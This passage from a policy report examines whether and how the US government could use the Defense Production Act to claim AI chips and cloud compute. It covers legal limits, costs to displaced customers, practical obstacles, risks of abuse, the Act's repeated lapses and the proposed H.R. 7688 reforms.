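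Providers may also face claims from people who were not their customers. Baker thinks section 707 does not protect providers from tort claims, which are lawsuits over injuries and other wrongs. For example, a patient might sue the provider if a hospital lost its computing capacity and gave the wrong treatment as a result.

### Demanding something the company does not make

The government's case would be weakest if it ordered a company to supply a product or service the company does not offer. Baker reports that FEMA and Homeland Security seem to think the Act allows such orders. He argues that Congress should have made that power explicit, and DPAS generally lets suppliers refuse these orders. During the pandemic, officials handled the issue case by case. Ford and General Motors did not normally make ventilators, so they worked with companies that did.

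In Anthropic's case, the equivalent would have been an order to retrain Claude without its safety restrictions. Rozenshtein compares this to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A judge in New York refused one of those requests. The government would have a better argument under the Act than it did against Apple, because the Act expressly lets it compel companies and covers services needed to develop critical technology. But a retrained model looks a lot like a new product, and Anthropic could also have argued that the government was forcing it to express values it rejects.

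Most orders for compute would avoid these difficulties, because different customers can use the same chips. They would arise if an agency wanted a classified facility from a provider that sells only ordinary cloud services, or asked a chip designer to change its product. The agency might do better to order standard capacity and add the security itself, though that could take too long in an emergency.

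### Chips and data centres abroad

Title I cannot speed up production in Taiwan, but a rated order could bind the Arizona plant of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. The Pentagon also has supply arrangements with several allies, under which foreign companies can voluntarily agree to put American orders first.

The government has more control over chips that are about to leave the country. The Federation of American Scientists notes that Title I can put domestic customers ahead of exports. Baker reports that the United States also used Title I to help an ally in 2003, when it gave a DX rating to an order of GPS receivers for British forces in Iraq. An allied government short of AI chips could ask for similar treatment.

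It is less clear whether an order would cover data centres that American cloud companies own abroad. Courts generally presume that American laws apply only within the United States unless Congress indicates otherwise, and the host government might object. The companies could still free up chips in the United States by moving some customers' work to those data centres.

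## What a government claim would cost, and how it could be misused

An order for AI compute could be lawful and still do more harm than good. A priority rating doesn't create more chips, so at first other users lose whatever the government gains. Critics also doubt that agencies could quickly start using commercial capacity, and they worry about what else presidents might do with the power.

### Who would lose their chips

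During the semiconductor shortage, GAO asked experts how to reduce the risks to chip supplies. According to GAO's 2022 report, one expert warned that priority for defense comes "at the expense of some other customer", such as a maker of lifesaving medical equipment, infrastructure equipment or cars. GAO did not make this finding itself, but medical-device companies were worried enough that their trade association, AdvaMed, urged the administration to put health care first.

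Cloud capacity has similar users. A hospital may rely on rented chips to read scans, and an electric utility may use them to forecast demand. The provider might not know that it serves them. If the hospital buys its scan-reading software from a small company that rents the chips, the provider sees only the small company. That company may be on a cheap, interruptible plan, which would make it one of the first to lose service.

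The government's payment does not cover this kind of loss. In the earlier example, an agency took 10,000 chips for 90 days, or 21.6 million chip-hours. Suppose the existing customers were paying $3 an hour and the shortage has pushed the price of replacement capacity to $6. The agency pays the provider about $65 million. The displaced customers no longer pay that amount, but they need about $130 million to replace what they lost. Their extra expense of about $65 million is a cost of the order that appears in no federal budget. Their purchases of replacement capacity also displace other customers.

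Supporters reply that the law exists to let the government make this choice. Schadlow's *Rebooting the Defense Production Act*, a report for the Hudson Institute think tank, recounts that President Truman said in 1952 that the law let him "accept curtailment in civilian production" where defense required it. That is a good answer in a short emergency. If attackers were about to black out several states, it would be worth delaying a drug company's research by three months, and a hospital needs electricity more than scan-reading software.

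An emergency does not justify taking more chips or cloud capacity than it requires. GAO notes that agencies may not use a rating to get items sooner, or in larger quantities, than national defense needs. But agencies cannot see which unrated orders a company has delayed, so an agency that takes chips might never learn that a hospital's order was among them. It could ask the provider beforehand which customers support essential services. The government could also rate those customers' contracts, but if it rated too many, the ratings would no longer help anyone.

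A claim that lasts for years is harder to defend. Two of the experts GAO interviewed thought Title I could help the defense sector in an emergency but would not be effective in the long term. One reason, according to the expert who warned about other customers, is that priority orders make it hard for chip companies to judge true demand and decide how much to invest. Cloud companies that feared losing their place in the queue for AI chips might order more than they needed, and a chipmaker could mistake the excess for real demand.

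Other experts opposed having the government allocate chips according to industries' needs. One thought it could not react fast enough, and another thought chips were too specialised. Specialisation is less of a problem for AI compute, since many customers can use the same chips. Speed is a bigger problem, because demand for compute can jump within weeks.

### Whether the government could use the capacity

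A DX rating does not shorten the time needed to meet federal security requirements. Before a federal agency puts sensitive data on a commercial cloud, officials normally have to approve the security of that particular service, which can take months. That approval does not automatically cover the provider's other machines, and many of its AI chips may be in data centres that no agency has approved. Classified work also needs secured facilities and staff with clearances.

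Security approval could be a serious obstacle for the agency trying to protect the power grid. A list of unrepaired flaws in the grid's software would be very useful to an attacker, so the agency would not want to store it on an unapproved cluster. The Strategic Compute Reserve would address this by certifying data centres in peacetime. Without something like it, the agency might have to either wait for approval or waive its own security rules.

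Whether moving the data is a problem depends on the job. A terabyte of software code would take about 13 minutes to transfer over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. Ten petabytes of satellite images, which the military might need to retrain a model, would take about 93 days on the same connection, so a 90-day order would end before the last images arrived. A connection ten times faster would cut the transfer to about nine days.

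Training runs are awkward to interrupt because thousands of chips have to work in step. Companies regularly save their progress, so a company that stops a run might lose only a few hours of work. But if a provider takes 1,000 chips from a 10,000-chip run, the other 9,000 may sit idle until engineers rearrange the job. Stopping a separate 1,000-chip run would free as many chips and do less damage. The chips' location also matters to the agency, because 10,000 chips scattered across several data centres might be fine for checking separate pieces of software but would be poor for training one large model.

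Chips also come without an AI model. If the agency wants to use a leading company's model, it might do better to send that company a rated order for its AI service. The company would then have to serve the agency ahead of its other customers, and the agency would not need to run the chips itself.

The government's record in the pandemic is not reassuring. In November 2020, GAO reported that agencies had trouble tracking contracts with priority ratings, even though there were few of them. GAO had identified just 43 contracts and agreements in which agencies used ratings or paid to expand production of COVID-19 medical supplies. The White House budget office did not create a way to collect the information until July 2021, more than a year into the pandemic.

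FEMA also struggled to set up its voluntary agreement with medical suppliers in time to make much difference. Its officials told GAO that this was partly because of the waiting periods the law requires. An agreement among cloud providers could face the same delays if the government didn't start work on it until a crisis began.

Officials told GAO that the government's own programme offices are also confused about passing ratings down the supply chain. Health and Human Services has since trained its contracting officials and the companies that receive its orders, while the Pentagon has been updating its manual and course. This confusion would matter little if an agency ordered time on chips that a provider had already installed, but it would matter more if the provider had to buy equipment to fill the order. For example, a supplier of network switches that had never heard of DPAS might not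 give the purchase priority.

### How far "national defense" has stretched

In *The Defense Production Act*, a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) argues that a law made for war has become "a general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention". He says administrations of both parties have used it to subsidise favoured industries under an ever-expanding definition of national defense.

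The Act's definition of national defence has grown. In 1950 it centred on the armed forces and atomic energy. Schadlow reports that it included energy in general by 1992, emergency preparedness from 1994, critical infrastructure from 2003 and homeland security from 2009. The Obama administration used the Act to support biofuels for the Navy, and Biden used it for solar panels. In October 2026, the Trump administration said its latest spending under the Act would lower fuel prices, though experts were sceptical, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* (2026). The same month, Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reported that the latest money was for a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York.

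But these recent examples mostly involve Title III subsidies, which cost taxpayers money but don't take a product away from another customer. We therefore can't infer much from them about how presidents would use priority orders. Congress also wrote the broader definitions into the law, and the Act's powers were always extensive. Law professor Dan Farber (2026), in *Would You Believe That, by Law, Renewables are a National Defense Priority?*, thinks the Act contemplates "fairly heavy-handed economic control", as one would expect of a wartime law.

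The critics have better examples in the history of Title I. In 1974, President Nixon gave the Trans-Alaska Pipeline priority for key materials, and critics said this forced sellers to supply it "at any price". In 2001, the government used the Act to get natural gas to California during an energy crisis. Schadlow agrees with critics who blamed the crisis on the state's bad management and policies, and NTU says the intervention arguably bankrupted gas suppliers. Similarly, an agency that had failed to plan for its compute needs could call the resulting shortage an emergency and make other customers bear the consequences.

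NTU compares the Act to the 2001 authorization for the War on Terror to warn about open-ended grants of power. NTU would let the president keep acting alone on a narrow set of needs directly related to defense, while newer uses would expire after a set time or require further action by Congress. Under this rule, a military order for compute could go ahead as usual, but Dodge's public cloud would probably need a vote. The order to protect the grid is a harder case, though an expiry date would suit it better than a prior vote because the agency could start work immediately.

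NTU also fears that companies will be more reluctant to build AI chip factories in the United States if a president can direct their output. The effect is probably small for ordinary rated orders, since the factory still sells its chips at the usual price. The risk may be greater for cloud companies, whose customers could move important work abroad to keep it out of the government's reach.

The military's use of Maven against Iran is now an obvious example of a connection between AI and national defense, which weakens another of NTU's arguments. During the Biden administration, NTU wrote that there was very little provable connection between the two.

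### Officials who rarely use the Act

A retired senior congressman with long experience of defense told Schadlow that "virtually no one, including me, really understands" the Act. She found no complete record of its uses. She says the Pentagon offices that handle it are often understaffed and lack the expertise to judge many projects, and that other agencies have similar problems. She still wants the government to use the Act, but more strategically, to strengthen the defense industry. Cecire (2025) also found the Act's recent use inconsistent and "unevenly coordinated".

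The government's inexperience with the allocation power is a particular worry. The pandemic order for medical supplies was the only allocation order from fiscal year 2018 to 2024, and FEMA officials told GAO it was the first ever to cover finished products instead of raw materials. Health and Human Services used the authority to make two companies sell it a shipment of imported face masks. Deciding which of a cloud provider's customers should stop work would be harder, because officials would need to know which jobs can move elsewhere, which can pause, and which would endanger people if they failed.

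### Getting compliance without an order

The government may not have to issue an order. Baker points out that companies can comply simply because the power is available. A cloud provider that expects a rated order might free up 10,000 chips after a phone call.

Supporters see this informality as a merit of the Act because the agency gets its chips sooner, the provider can choose the least harmful way to supply them, and nobody has to go to court. Critics consider it dangerous because a phone call needs no written finding, rating or signature, so Congress and the courts may have nothing to review. The customers who lose their chips might not learn that the government was involved.

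The provider also takes a risk if it drops customers without a formal order, because it is less clear that section 707 protects it in that case. The Eastern Air Lines ruling provides some support for the view that it does.

If officials could lawfully order the chips anyway, asking first is reasonable, and a written record of the request would address much of the concern. A threat to use the Act is more troubling when officials want something the Act may not cover. The Pentagon made such a threat to change Anthropic's terms, but it did not work.

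### A law that keeps expiring

Congress can limit the Act by changing it or letting it expire. It accidentally let most of the Act lapse at the end of September 2025 and did not revive it until November 12, when President Trump signed a stopgap spending law. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) counts this as one of at least two lapses in 40 years. An earlier one lasted from October 1990 to August 1991, a period that included the Gulf War.

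The November law extended the Act only to January 30, 2026. In December, Congress used the annual defense authorization law to extend it again, to September 30, 2026. Trump signed another stopgap on September 2, after votes of 90–6 in the Senate and 370–48 in the House, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. The draft text in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moves the Act's expiry date to December 11.

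As of December 5, 2026, Title I appears to be in force, with six days left before it expires. *White House Sends Congress ‘Anomalies’ Requests for Stopgap Funding* (Rosenberg, 2026) reported that in late November lawmakers were discussing another stopgap. That stopgap could extend Title I again.

If the Act lapsed again, agencies could not use Title I to place new rated orders for compute. The provisions on liability protection and voluntary agreements do not expire, so cloud providers could still plan together under section 708. A standby agreement would presumably still bind the companies that signed it, which is another reason to make one before a crisis.

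### What the House bill would change

The main proposal for a longer renewal is H.R. 7688, which would extend the Act to September 30, 2031. It would also tighten Title I, although the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) and the bill's text seem to differ on how much.

The Research Service reads the bill as allowing the president to invoke Title I only to address a national emergency he has declared, a natural disaster he has declared under the Stafford Act (the main disaster-relief law), or a public health emergency. He would also have to make the findings about scarcity and civilian hardship that the law already requires. On this reading, an agency could not claim chips to search the grid's software for flaws unless the president first declared a national emergency. He might have to do that before any attack, and the announcement could alert the attacker.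 An older declaration about cyberattacks might serve instead, if one was still in force.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) appears to set a narrower limit, because it puts the three emergencies into section 101(b), which covers general civilian distribution. An order for 10,000 chips from one provider would probably not trigger that section. This reading also makes more sense in practice. The Pentagon puts ratings on its routine purchases, and a committee that wanted to stop this outside emergencies would surely have said so clearly.

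The table applies the two readings to three possible orders.

| Order | If the emergency test covers only general civilian distribution | If the emergency test covers all of Title I |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 chips for routine military work | No declared emergency needed | Needs a declared emergency |
| 10,000 chips to find flaws in grid software before an attack | No declared emergency needed | Needs a declared emergency |
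| Dividing the supply of AI chips among civilian industries | Needs a declared emergency | Needs a declared emergency |

The bill would limit control of general civilian distribution to one year. The president could extend that limit by up to 180 days if he reported to Congress that national defense required it. He could therefore ration AI chips among industries for at most about 18 months.

In a smaller edit that would affect every priority order, the bill would change "necessary or appropriate" in section 101(a) to "necessary". An agency that could rent spare chips elsewhere might then struggle to show that it needed to take chips from other customers. But the president would still decide what was necessary, and courts might be reluctant to second-guess him.

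Some of the bill's other changes would give the government more power. The bill would adopt the $100,000 maximum fine that FEMA proposed. It would also let agencies waive or revise their rules to speed up purchases of critical technologies. If that term covers AI chips, Commerce might give suppliers less time to respond to a rated order.

The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill, H.R. 7688, by 41–0 on April 15, 2026. An amendment filed in June with the House Rules Committee (2026), apparently for the annual defense authorization bill, included the same time limit on controlling civilian distribution. The Senate had no companion bill as of August 13, according to the Congressional Research Service, and H.R. 7688 does not appear to have become law since. A simple extension in the next stopgap would leave the current Title I powers unchanged.
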